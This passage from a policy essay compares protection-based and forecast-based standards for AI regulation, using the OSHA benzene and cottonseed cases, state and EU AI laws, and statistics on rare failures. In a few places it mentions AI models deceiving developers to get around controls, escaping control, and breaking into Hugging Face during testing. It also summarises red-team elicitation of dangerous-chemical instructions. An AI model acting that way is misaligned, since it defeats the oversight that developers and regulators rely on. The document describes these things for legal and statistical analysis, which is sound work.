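An industry witness estimated that the lower limit would prevent at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. That is roughly one death per 90,000 workers each year, or one per 2,000 workers over a 45-year career. OSHA put the cost at $266 million for equipment, around $200 million to run it in the first year and $34 million a year after that. If the witness was right, the later running costs alone come to about $100 million for each death prevented. OSHA rejected his estimate as unreliable and added that it had to choose the most protective level anyway.

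A federal appeals court struck down the new limit, and the Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four. The five justices in the majority disagreed on some of the reasons, so Justice John Paul Stevens's opinion was a plurality opinion, the one with the most support among them. Two justices joined all of it, and Lewis Powell joined most of it.

Stevens based his argument on the word "safe". A standard has to be reasonably necessary or appropriate to make a workplace safe, so OSHA must first find the workplace unsafe. But "safe" doesn't mean free of risk, since few people would call driving a car or breathing city air unsafe. He concluded that a workplace is unsafe only if it exposes workers to a significant risk of harm, and that OSHA had to find such a risk before issuing a permanent standard.

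He also worried that OSHA could impose huge costs across American industry for little benefit if evidence that a substance causes cancer at high doses were enough to justify the lowest feasible exposure limit. Government researchers had listed 2,415 possible workplace carcinogens.

In a part of the opinion that Powell did not join, Stevens said that OSHA must show that a significant risk more likely than not exists. This was stricter than *Ethyl*, in which the D.C. Circuit had set no fixed probability. But he said OSHA would not have to wait for workers to die. It didn't need "anything approaching scientific certainty", and it could use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. It could also decide for itself which risks were significant. As a guide, he said that a 1 in a billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly was not significant, but that a reasonable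 person might well consider a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying from regularly inhaling petrol vapour significant.

The industry's own estimate of 1 in 2,000 over a career is much closer to the second figure than to the first. OSHA could perhaps have accepted the estimate and explained why two deaths every six years mattered. Stevens mentioned that its reasoning could be read this way, but found that OSHA had never said so. OSHA lost because it had not found that the risk was significant. Stevens expressed no opinion on whether the evidence could have supported that finding.

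### Powell, Rehnquist and Marshall

Powell agreed that OSHA needed to find a significant risk, but thought it had at least tried to. If no known method could put a reasonable number on the risk, he would have let the agency rely on expert opinion. He also thought a standard isn't "reasonably necessary" if its cost is "wholly disproportionate" to the expected benefit. An industry that spends heavily on one small risk has less to spend on larger ones, so he thought ignoring cost could leave workers less safe overall.

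Justice William Rehnquist provided the fifth vote for a different reason: he thought Congress had unconstitutionally delegated legislative power to the Secretary of Labor. Where no safe level is known, the Act requires the Secretary to protect workers completely if he can, but doesn't specify how much protection he must provide if he can't. Rehnquist called the feasibility requirement "a legislative mirage" because members of Congress had each seen in it what they wanted. He believed only Congress should decide whether to disregard a statistical chance of future deaths because preventing them costs too much.

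His objection applies at least as strongly to the words "necessary or desirable", which also leave the hard choice to a regulator. Stevens made a milder version of it, warning that the Act might be unconstitutional if it let OSHA regulate without assessing whether a risk was significant. A legislature applying the protection standard to AI could reduce the problem by specifying the harms to be prevented, the level of protection it wanted and the longest delay a regulator could impose.

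Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented for himself and three others. He pointed out that OSHA had heard many witnesses and compiled a large record, and he denied that it had blindly followed its cancer policy. He also argued that facts alone can't settle whether a risk is tolerable, because that is partly a question of policy. Stevens accepted this point. Marshall's main warning was that when evidence is poor, the plurality's ruling left OSHA to either wait for deaths or "deceive the public" by announcing that a risk was significant without an adequate basis for saying so.

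Stevens replied that OSHA could have tried to estimate the risk but had not, partly because it believed that only absolute safety was acceptable. That is a fair answer for benzene, since workers had breathed it for decades and researchers could at least try to estimate the risk at low doses from the effects of high ones. Marshall's warning is harder to answer for an unreleased AI model. There are no heavily exposed hospitals to study, and a regulator who had to declare the risk significant might well invent a number.

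The plurality's reasoning doesn't transfer easily to the Atomic Energy Act. Stevens derived the requirement to find a significant risk from the word "safe", which doesn't appear in section 161(b). That section lets the NRC act to "minimize danger", and even a small danger can be reduced. So the Atomic Energy Act doesn't require a finding about risk in the same way, even though its word "desirable" sounds almost interchangeable with "appropriate" in the statute Stevens was interpreting.

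### The cottonseed mills

Seven years after the benzene decision, a smaller case tested what OSHA could do for workers when it had not found a significant risk. Cotton dust can cause byssinosis, a disabling lung disease. In 1978 OSHA set a dust limit for cottonseed processing mills that was half the level it had allowed since 1971. A court sent the limit back over doubts that the industry could afford it. While OSHA was reconsidering, new studies found no excess byssinosis or bronchitis among American cottonseed workers. OSHA (1985) concluded that these workers would face no significant risk even without a limit. It exempted the mills from all dust limits and kept only a requirement for medical checks.

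The evidence was less reassuring than that conclusion suggests. One of the studies found that cottonseed workers as a group had reduced lung function. Some workers were unusually sensitive to dust, and nobody knew exactly how it damaged the lungs. In Egypt, where the mills were dustier, 35 of 110 workers examined had symptoms of byssinosis. Most of the doctors and health organisations that testified wanted OSHA to keep a limit. The American workers had been studied while a limit was in force, though many mills ignored it, so their health was an uncertain guide to what would happen without it.

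The mill owners' association also opposed the medical checks. It argued that after the benzene decision OSHA could impose nothing without a finding of significant risk. In *National Cottonseed Products Association v. Brock*, Ginsburg and Williams (1987) disagreed, holding that a "real possibility" of significant risk was enough to require monitoring alone. They relied on a passage in which Stevens had said that OSHA could use medical monitoring as a "backstop", to check its assumptions and to move unusually vulnerable workers out of danger.

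Workers had a medical examination when they started the job and another every two years, or every six months if they showed symptoms, and a doctor could recommend limiting their exposure to dust. OSHA estimated the total cost at $70,671, a small sum for an industry with annual revenues of $777.6 million. Cottonseed mills remain subject only to the medical provisions and the related record-keeping, according to OSHA's *Cotton Dust* (2025).

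The case suggests that a regulator can ask for less evidence when a measure is less burdensome. If she couldn't justify delaying the hospital model, she might still require its developer to watch for users probing hospital networks and report them. But monitoring protects people only if it reveals trouble early enough for someone to act. A doctor can notice that a worker's lungs are getting weaker and move him to a less dusty job, but an attack on a hospital may give no warning before the records disappear.

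### Whether "necessary" hides a forecast

Critics of the protection standard can argue that it always depends on a forecast, even if the regulator never writes one down. People don't need protection from something that can't happen, and a regulator who can't address every hazard has to choose among them. The hospital regulator could worry that the model will write messages so persuasive that surgeons go on strike. The model can write persuasively, surgeons can read its messages, and a six-month delay would keep them from being persuaded during that time. If she ignores this danger but acts on the danger of a cyberattack, it is probably because she thinks a strike is much less likely.

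OSHA's conduct in the benzene case supports the critics. Its policy implied that any amount of benzene was dangerous, yet it set the limit at 1 part per million, required no medical checks below half that level and left out about 795,000 petrol-station workers. Stevens took the limit and the threshold for medical checks as a tacit admission that some risks are too small to regulate. Even the 1973 nuclear decision that excluded cost from judgments about adequate protection accepted that deciding whether a threat exists involves assessing "the nature and extent of the risks".

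Defenders can answer with the example of lifeboats. A ship needs a seat for everyone aboard, and nobody would propose halving the seats if new statistics showed that ships sink half as often as people had thought. The number depends on how many people are exposed and what they would need if the ship sank. A regulator can similarly ask whether hospitals could still treat emergency patients during a cyberattack. Engineers can test this by disconnecting a hospital's network for an afternoon, without knowing how often attackers will try.

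Under the protection standard, somebody still has to decide which dangers to plan for, such as sinking ships but not meteorites. That decision requires much less than a forecast. The regulator only has to separate credible dangers from far-fetched ones, and testers who have watched a model break into a copy of a hospital network have good reason to call an attack credible. Under the forecast standard, she would have to show that the chance of an attack exceeds the break-even probability of 0.8%. The forecasters in the case disagree by a factor of 2,000 about how likely an attack is, but they all agree that one is possible, and for a necessary measure the protection standard relies on that agreement.

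The critics' case is stronger for desirable measures. Once hospitals have adequate protection, the regulator has to decide whether extra protection is worth $2 billion, which seems hard to do without some idea of how often it would be used. The same issue arose in nuclear law. When the NRC wrote cost into its 1985 backfit rule, it also had to analyse how each change would affect the risk to the public. The Union of Concerned Scientists complained that this would make the agency rely too heavily on probabilistic risk assessment, a technique for estimating the chance of an accident. The court threw out the rule without deciding that point.

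A regulator's own forecast can also influence how much protection she considers adequate. If she privately thinks an attack very unlikely, she may settle for less. This is a reason to take Rehnquist's advice and have the legislature set the level, since its members can argue about the odds in public and voters can remove them. Likelihood would still matter. If later tests showed that the model could not get into a real hospital's network, the regulator would have to let the developer release it, though continued disagreement among forecasters alone would not oblige her to.

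## Which of the two tests AI laws apply

Legislatures in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that cover the most capable AI models, and a British MP has introduced a bill to ban some future ones. These rules usually apply to a developer because its model is large enough or because its system does something on a list. Most of them don't require anyone to find first that harm is likely.

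California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Orzechowski, Touma and colleagues, 2026). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed agreed amendments in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that takes effect on the same day as New York's, though some duties begin in 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). So in December 2026, only the Californian and European laws are binding.

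| Law and status in December 2026 | What someone must find | Who finds it, and on what evidence | Result | Kind of trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53: in force | The model took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train; for most duties, the company also earns over $500 million a year | The developer, from its own records | Publish a safety plan, assess catastrophic risks, report incidents | Category (size) |
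| New York RAISE Act: starts January 2027 | As in California | As in California | As in California, plus a registration form | Category (size) |
| Illinois SB 315: starts January 2027 | As in California | As in California; an outside auditor checks compliance from 2028 | As in New York, plus a yearly audit | Category (size) |
| EU bans on manipulating people or exploiting their vulnerabilities: in force | The system distorts behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm | National authorities, from the system's design and effects | Ban | Forecast in each case |
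| EU bans on untargeted face scraping and on reading emotions at work: in force | The system does the listed thing | National authorities, from how and where people use it | Ban | Category (use) |
| EU rules on models with systemic risk: in force | The model has very advanced capabilities | The developer and the European Commission, from computing power and tests | Test the model, reduce risks, report incidents; the Commission can seek a restriction | Category (capability), then judgement in each case |
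| UK bill, ban on superintelligence: not law | Someone is trying to build a system that could seriously damage national security, or is reckless about doing so | A criminal court, from evidence about the work | Ban, with up to life imprisonment | Category (capability) |
| UK bill, emergency directions: not law | A dangerous skill poses a material risk or is close to doing so, and an order is necessary | The Home Secretary, on a reasonable belief with stated evidence | Order to stop or change the work | Both standards combined |

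### What the American states require

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

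A large developer has to write a safety plan because of its revenue and the size of its model, even if the model turns out to be harmless. The definition's wording resembles a forecast standard, but it only determines what the plan must cover. "Foreseeable" is also weaker than "likely", since a homeowner can foresee a fire without expecting one. The law sets no minimum probability, so developers can be required to plan for a harm that has never happened.

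The legislature gave an equally modest reason for acting. It recorded a "concern" that advanced AI systems "could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks", much as Congress in 1954 referred to possible damage from nuclear facilities. In Illinois, the sponsor of SB 315 said that its purpose was to put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. These protective reasons support a fairly light burden. A legislature needs less evidence to order a plan than to order a delay, as was true of the medical checks in the cottonseed mills.

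Under SB 53, no official can stop a model on the ground that its developer has found a catastrophic risk. The developer sets its own capability thresholds and describes in its plan how it will take the results of assessing models against them into account when deciding on a release. It must then follow that plan, so a company that promises to hold back any model that can design a pathogen breaks the law if it releases one. The state enforces this restriction, but the company decides what triggers it and can later weaken that trigger, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

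The definition leaves out some serious harms. In the hospital-network case, the developer might not have to plan for the attack if criminals direct the model at every step, because the attack would then have human oversight and it involves none of the listed weapons. Even a $500 billion loss could therefore fall outside the law. Harms that build up over many incidents, such as fraud, also fall outside it, however large the total.

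SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but only one of the four kinds can occur before anyone is harmed. In that kind, a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. By contrast, a developer has to report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, only if someone is killed or injured as a result. OpenAI's models apparently injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so a similar break-in would be reportable only if it involved deception of this kind.

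### What New York gave up

New York's lawmakers originally went further, passing a bill in June 2025 that barred a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This preventive restriction required a judgement about each model. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the early RAISE proposal covered only harm that was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, a narrower standard than California's.

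New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed and replaced those provisions. The amended law uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as SB 53, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes, and does not ban deploying a dangerous model. New York therefore now covers less certain risks but does less about them. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

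One section still provides that no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement contains the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people. A developer complies by filing it and paying a share of the regulator's costs. The requirement only resembles a licence, because nobody reviews whether the model is safe. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

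Illinois added an independent audit, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls its most notable addition to the Californian template. Under a pre-passage version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may see unredacted documents and cannot have a financial interest in the developer. That partly answers the complaint that outsiders can't check a company's promises. But the auditor can't block a release, and because it reports on whether the developer has followed the law and its own plan, a developer with a weak plan could pass.

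### Two kinds of European ban

The EU AI Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, which fits the expected-harm test. But officials don't apply that test to every practice that Article 5 of the Act prohibits.

The Act's ban on manipulation does require something like a forecast. It covers subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour, but only if they cause or are "reasonably likely to cause" significant harm. The ban on exploiting people's age, disability or poverty has a similar condition. The Act gives no percentage for "reasonably likely". The phrase seems to require more than a bare possibility, but a court could read it as less than a 50% chance.

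Other bans have no such condition. A company may not build a facial recognition database by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or security camera footage. An employer also may not use AI to infer workers' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. An authority only has to show that the system does what the ban describes. Social scoring falls between the two kinds, because the authority must show that a score leads to unfair treatment, or to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated setting, but not that further harm is likely.

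### A harmless system in a banned category

Suppose a design studio with six employees installs a program that guesses from their faces when they are sad and plays more cheerful music. All six asked for it, it keeps no records, and the owner never sees what it detects. The program still infers emotions at work, and its purpose is neither medical nor safety-related, so the ban applies even if the studio can prove that nobody will be hurt.

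Suppose the studio uses a different program, which tries to make people drink more water by playing messages too quiet to hear consciously. Article 5 allows this subliminal technique if significant harm isn't reasonably likely. The same article therefore forbids one harmless program and allows the other.

Under the forecast standard, the ban on the music program is a mistake because it prevents no harm and takes away something the employees like. A defender of the protection standard would reply that the legislature was protecting employees in general, many of whom can't freely refuse when an employer wants to watch their faces. An official who had to judge each workplace would need to find out whether the consent was real and whether the records had been deleted, and the next software update might change the answer.

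Whether that reply succeeds depends on what else is in the category. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 emotion-reading systems are harmful, and that an inspector judges each system correctly 95% of the time. The inspector would let 45 harmful systems through and wrongly stop 5 harmless ones. A complete ban would stop all 1,000 systems, which is 45 more harmful ones and 95 more harmless ones than the inspector would stop. Leaving aside the cost of inspections, the ban is therefore better if a harmful system does more than about twice as much damage as a harmless one does good.

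If only 100 of the 1,000 systems were harmful, the same inspector would let 5 harmful systems through and wrongly stop 45 harmless ones. The ban would stop those 5 but also another 855 harmless systems, so it would be better than inspection only if a harmful system did more than 171 times as much damage as a harmless one does good.

A legislature that bans a category of AI systems therefore still has to estimate roughly how many systems in it are harmful and how bad the harm is. But it makes that judgement once, in public, so officials don't have to repeat it for each system. The case for a category ban is strongest when nearly all the systems are harmful or a single mistake would be disastrous. It is weakest when the category mixes a few moderately harmful systems with many useful ones. An exemption would then be a less restrictive alternative.

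The EU allows exemptions for many of the AI systems it regulates but doesn't ban, such as those that help to choose job applicants. The Act lists these uses as high-risk, but a developer can avoid most of the duties if its system only performs a minor task, such as sorting applications by date, and poses no significant risk of harm. This exemption doesn't apply to banned practices.

### Europe's most capable models, and those still under test

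The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It defines this as a risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of their actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread widely. As in California, it can be foreseeable rather than actual.

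A developer can come under these rules without anyone forecasting an effect, because the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. If the argument fails, the developer must test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

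The European Commission may then request, "where necessary and appropriate", that a developer restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it, and it can fine a developer that refuses. That wording is close to the Atomic Energy Act's "necessary or desirable" and doesn't expressly require a finding that harm is likely. The AI Act is more specific about when the Commission may take the milder step of requesting measures to reduce a risk. Its evaluation must have raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. A court would presumably expect at least as good a reason for a recall.

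These powers largely do not cover models that a company is still testing. The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Huijts, a lawyer at Geradin Partners, argued in 2026 that incidents in controlled test environments may therefore fall outside the EU's rules. The Hugging Face break-in was an accident of this kind. The Act might never apply to a powerful model that a company used only for its own research.

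The American laws cover part of this gap. SB 53 applies to a developer once it starts training a frontier model. Every three months, a large developer must normally send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, but the law gives the state no power to stop the work.

Britain has less than either. Mondaq reports that Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that existing protections are aimed at people who use AI systems rather than those who build them. The government's AI Security Institute studies risks during development but can't demand access to a model. The committee recommended a law that would cover the whole life of an AI system and require official approval before anyone uses a high-risk one.

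### Banning a system that doesn't exist yet

The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, would apply much earlier. Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in Parliament on 8 September 2026. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government won't support the bill, though it is exploring narrower measures. Bills introduced in this way rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

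The draft defines a superintelligence as an AI system that "can cause serious damage" to the UK's security because it can overcome or evade the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. "Can" refers to a hazard, so prosecutors wouldn't have to show that the system was likely to attack anyone. The draft applies the protection standard to a whole category. The inspector calculation also favours a ban if superintelligence is as dangerous as the bill's supporters believe, because the harm from allowing even one dangerous system could outweigh all the benefits lost.

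But a ban on building something has to cover the work that leads to it, and somebody must forecast which work that is. The draft replaces this forecast with a list of skills, including hacking and manipulation, and treats work designed to materially improve them as facilitating superintelligence. Under that wording, a company that trained a model to break into copies of hospital networks so that hospitals could fix the networks' weaknesses could be committing a crime, and its good intentions would be no defence. The ban could therefore hinder the repairs that Kapoor and Narayanan prefer to restrictions on models.

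For ordinary developers, the Home Secretary would have to set precautions and explain them to Parliament in a "precautionary assessment". She would have to describe how the danger could arise, how each precaution would reduce it, and why the precautions together are adequate and go no further than necessary. The draft doesn't require her to estimate the probability of a disaster, but the burden on each developer must be proportionate to the risk that its work will improve one of the listed skills, so likelihood still affects how far the rules may go.

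The emergency powers combine the two standards. The Home Secretary could order a developer to stop if she reasonably believed that a listed skill posed a material risk to national security, or was approaching that level, and that the order was necessary. She could do this even if the developer had broken no rule, but she would have to state her evidence and consider whether a less restrictive measure would be enough.

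An American bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which is unlikely to pass Congress, covers a wider category of systems. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that it would permanently ban any system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Only the second half of that definition mentions a danger. The bill would therefore ban a system that was better than people at thinking but had no means of hurting them, even though the British definition wouldn't count it as a superintelligence.

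## Rare harms and what a clean record can show

Most of these laws leave developers to test their own models, and a developer whose tests find no harm will want to cite the results as evidence that the model is safe. Those results may be good evidence or nearly worthless, depending on how rare the feared harm is and how often people will use the model.

### The rule of three

Suppose testers ask the hospital model 3,000 times to help them break into a hospital network, and it refuses every time. Let *p* be the chance that it helps with any one request. If each result is independent of the others, the chance of 3,000 refusals in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. This chance falls as *p* rises, and by convention statisticians rule out any *p* that would make it less than 5%.

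With *n* tests, the largest value they can't rule out solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

**upper bound on *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n***

Under the rule of three, if a model passes every test, the upper bound on its failure rate is about three divided by the number of tests, with 95% confidence. For 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a billion uses would produce a million failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while language models in public use answer billions a day. The developer would need three billion clean tests to lower the bound to one failure in a billion uses.

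The million failures are an upper bound, and the true number could be zero. A developer might prefer a best estimate. A formula by the mathematician Laplace puts the failure rate after a clean run at 1 ÷ (*n* + 2), or about 333,000 failures in a billion uses. But the formula assumes that before the tests every failure rate from 0 to 100% was equally plausible. Someone who knew the model well might have expected a much lower rate before the tests, and their estimate afterward would be much lower too. The best estimate after a clean run therefore depends heavily on what people believed beforehand.

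The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If the testers wrote 30 requests and reworded each one 100 times, they may have closer to 30 independent trials than 3,000, which would raise the bound to about 10%. If criminals use cleverer requests than the testers did, the bound doesn't apply to those requests.

Whether 3,000 clean tests are enough depends on how often the system will be used and how much harm one failure could do. The tests are reassuring for a program that helps a hospital answer 5,000 questions about parking, since a bound of one failure in 1,000 allows about five wrong answers. But if attackers will make 10,000 attempts to get help from the hospital model, the same bound allows ten successes, and one might be enough to cause serious harm.

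A clean record is weakest as evidence about disasters counted by the year. Suppose four years pass without an AI catastrophe. Even if each year were an independent trial with the same risk, the original equation would put the upper bound on that risk at about 53% a year. (The shortcut of 3 ÷ *n* is too rough for so few trials.) Hardly anyone thinks the risk is that high, but this is for reasons other than the four clean years.

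### Learning from near misses

A count of clean tests leaves out useful information about how likely each request was to produce the unwanted behaviour. Jones and colleagues call this likelihood the request's "elicitation probability". Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model might refuse a request 999 times and grant it once. Two requests may both be refused in a test, even though one had a 1 in 50 chance of being granted and the other had almost none.

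The method measures this probability for every request in a small test, looks at how fast the highest values rise as the number of requests grows, and extends the trend. In an invented example, a developer tests 1,000 requests. The riskiest tenth each have at least a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of success, the riskiest hundredth have at least 1 in 1,000, and the single riskiest has about 1 in 32. As powers of ten, these are 10⁻⁶, 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹·⁵, so the exponent halves at each step. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in requests, the riskiest of 10,000 requests will succeed about 18% of the time and the riskiest of 100,000 about 42%. The developer can forecast this even though the model may not have given any harmful answers in the test.

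Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to the ten highest values, after taking logarithms twice. The straight-line form comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

To test the method, researchers had a version of Claude, Anthropic's model, write requests for instructions on making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to predict how risky the riskiest request would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The predictions came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests. Underestimates matter more than overestimates here because they give a developer false confidence. The average error was equivalent to a factor of about 50, so some of the misses were large.

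Most of these predictions concerned the chance of one particular harmful sentence, which is easy to compute but artificial. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale word. The average error fell to a factor of about 1.5. The predictions were also right in 75% of cases about whether the riskiest request would succeed more than half the time.

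They also found that the overall risk can be high even when no single request is very dangerous. If 500,000 requests each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is more than 99%. A developer who blocked only the worst requests would barely reduce that figure.

For a regulator who needs a forecast, this is an improvement on a clean record, but it has limits. Jones and colleagues drew the test requests and the later requests from the same source, whereas real attackers change their approach after a refusal. They checked extrapolations only up to about a thousandfold. Going from 1,000 tests to a billion uses is a millionfold extrapolation, and although they expect the trend to continue that far, they lacked the resources to check. The method also predicts only what a model will write, not the harm that follows.

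### When most alarms are false

A regulator might prefer to run her own test. Suppose 1,000 models are awaiting release and 5 of them could break into a typical hospital network. Her test flags 90% of the dangerous models but also 10% of the safe ones. On average, it flags 4.5 dangerous models and 99.5 safe ones, so only about 4% of the roughly 104 flagged models are dangerous.

The test is still informative. Before it, each model had a 0.5% chance of being dangerous. A flag raises that to 4.3%, and a pass lowers it to about 1 in 1,800. False alarms outnumber real ones because far more models are safe than dangerous. For half of the flagged models to be dangerous, she would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 10% to about 0.45%.

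The probable-harm test forbids the regulator from delaying all 104 flagged models. The expected-harm test supports delaying them if a dangerous model has more than about an 18% chance of leading to an attack. Each delay again costs $2 billion and halves the chance of a $500 billion attack, so the break-even probability for each flagged model is still 0.8%. If every dangerous model would otherwise cause an attack, each flagged model has a 4.3% chance of causing one, and a delay saves $10.8 billion on average. The regulator should then delay all 104, even though about 100 of the delays achieve nothing. But if a dangerous model leads to an attack only 1 time in 50, the chance for each flagged model is below 0.1%, and the average saving of about $0.2 billion doesn't cover the cost of a delay.

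Under the probable-risk test, she can't delay any particular flagged model, because she is only 4% sure that it poses a significant risk. Yet she is almost certain that at least one of the 104 does. She therefore couldn't justify the delays one by one, but she might be able to justify a single rule that delays every flagged model. OSHA wrote its benzene limit for workplaces in general and didn't have to show that each one was dangerous.

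Under the protection standard, she doesn't need the 4% figure to begin with. A failed test makes the danger credible, and if hospitals couldn't treat emergency patients during an attack, some protection is necessary. It is harder to show that no less restrictive alternative would protect patients about as well. One alternative is a second test. If it were equally accurate and made its mistakes independently of the first, it would flag about 4 of the remaining dangerous models and 10 of the safe ones. She could hold all 104 models for the few weeks retesting takes, then delay only the 14 flagged twice, about 29% of which would be dangerous.

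On average, that plan lets through about half a dangerous model that the first test had caught. If one attack would be catastrophic and the second test is the best available, she could defend delaying all 104 models until hospitals were ready. Her case for also delaying the other 896 would be much weaker, because that would stop, on average, half a dangerous model.

The regulator can calculate this only because the example gives the number of dangerous models. If 50 of the 1,000 were dangerous, the same test would flag 140 models, and 32% of those would be dangerous. If only 1 were dangerous, fewer than 1% of the flagged models would be dangerous. A laboratory can measure how often a test makes mistakes by trying it on models the laboratory already understands, but those trials can't show how common dangerous models are. Officials often turn to expert opinion to estimate that.

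### Asking people to forecast extinction

The most elaborate attempt to collect such opinions about very rare disasters was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, estimated the chances of various catastrophes, explained their reasons and tried to change one another's minds. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, while the superforecasters' median was 0.38%.

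The forecasters disagree more than the medians show. Narayanan and Kapoor note in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a quarter of the AI experts put the risk at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it so low that it is indistinguishable from zero on a graph.

Months of argument hardly changed either side's views, even though the most persuasive participants were offered money. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, since no outcome would prove them wrong for decades. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

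The choice of experts probably mattered too. A reader discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quoted the finding that about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes a strong interest in extinction risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Another reader pointed to a survey of the public in which estimates of extinction risk fell about a millionfold when the question asked for odds instead of a percentage. An employee of the institute replied that the tournament's participants were probably less easily swayed, but even a much smaller effect would matter because the two groups' medians differ only eightfold.

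By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both superforecasters and experts had underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. But the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple formula that extended existing trends.

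The 38 answers don't establish that the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction is also too low. The superforecasters may well have misjudged how powerful AI would become, which is part of the extinction question, but none of the answers bears directly on whether powerful AI would kill everybody. The institute found no significant correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about long-term risks.

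More recent surveys give higher figures for broader harms. AI researchers surveyed by *AI Impacts* in December 2024 gave a median 10% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The median in 2023 was 5%. The newer results were published in September 2026. Only about 10% of the invited researchers replied, so the result may overrepresent people who find the question interesting. Such selection was extreme in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), where people who came to a Harvard event on the subject gave a median of around 50% before it started.

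In a panel run by MIT researchers, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or very large-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* separates large and small disasters more clearly in its results from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period by 2100 if progress is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050.

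The two groups roughly agree on that last forecast, and it is high enough to satisfy even the probable-harm test. But it doesn't justify restricting any particular model, because it covers every AI system in the world over 25 years. A regulator deciding whether to restrict one model still has to work out how much that model adds to the risk.

### Whether a track record can expose an overestimate

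Narayanan and Kapoor argue that when forecasters disagree about rare disasters, we can't decide whom to trust by looking at who has been right before, because ordinary scoring methods barely penalize overestimating a very small chance.

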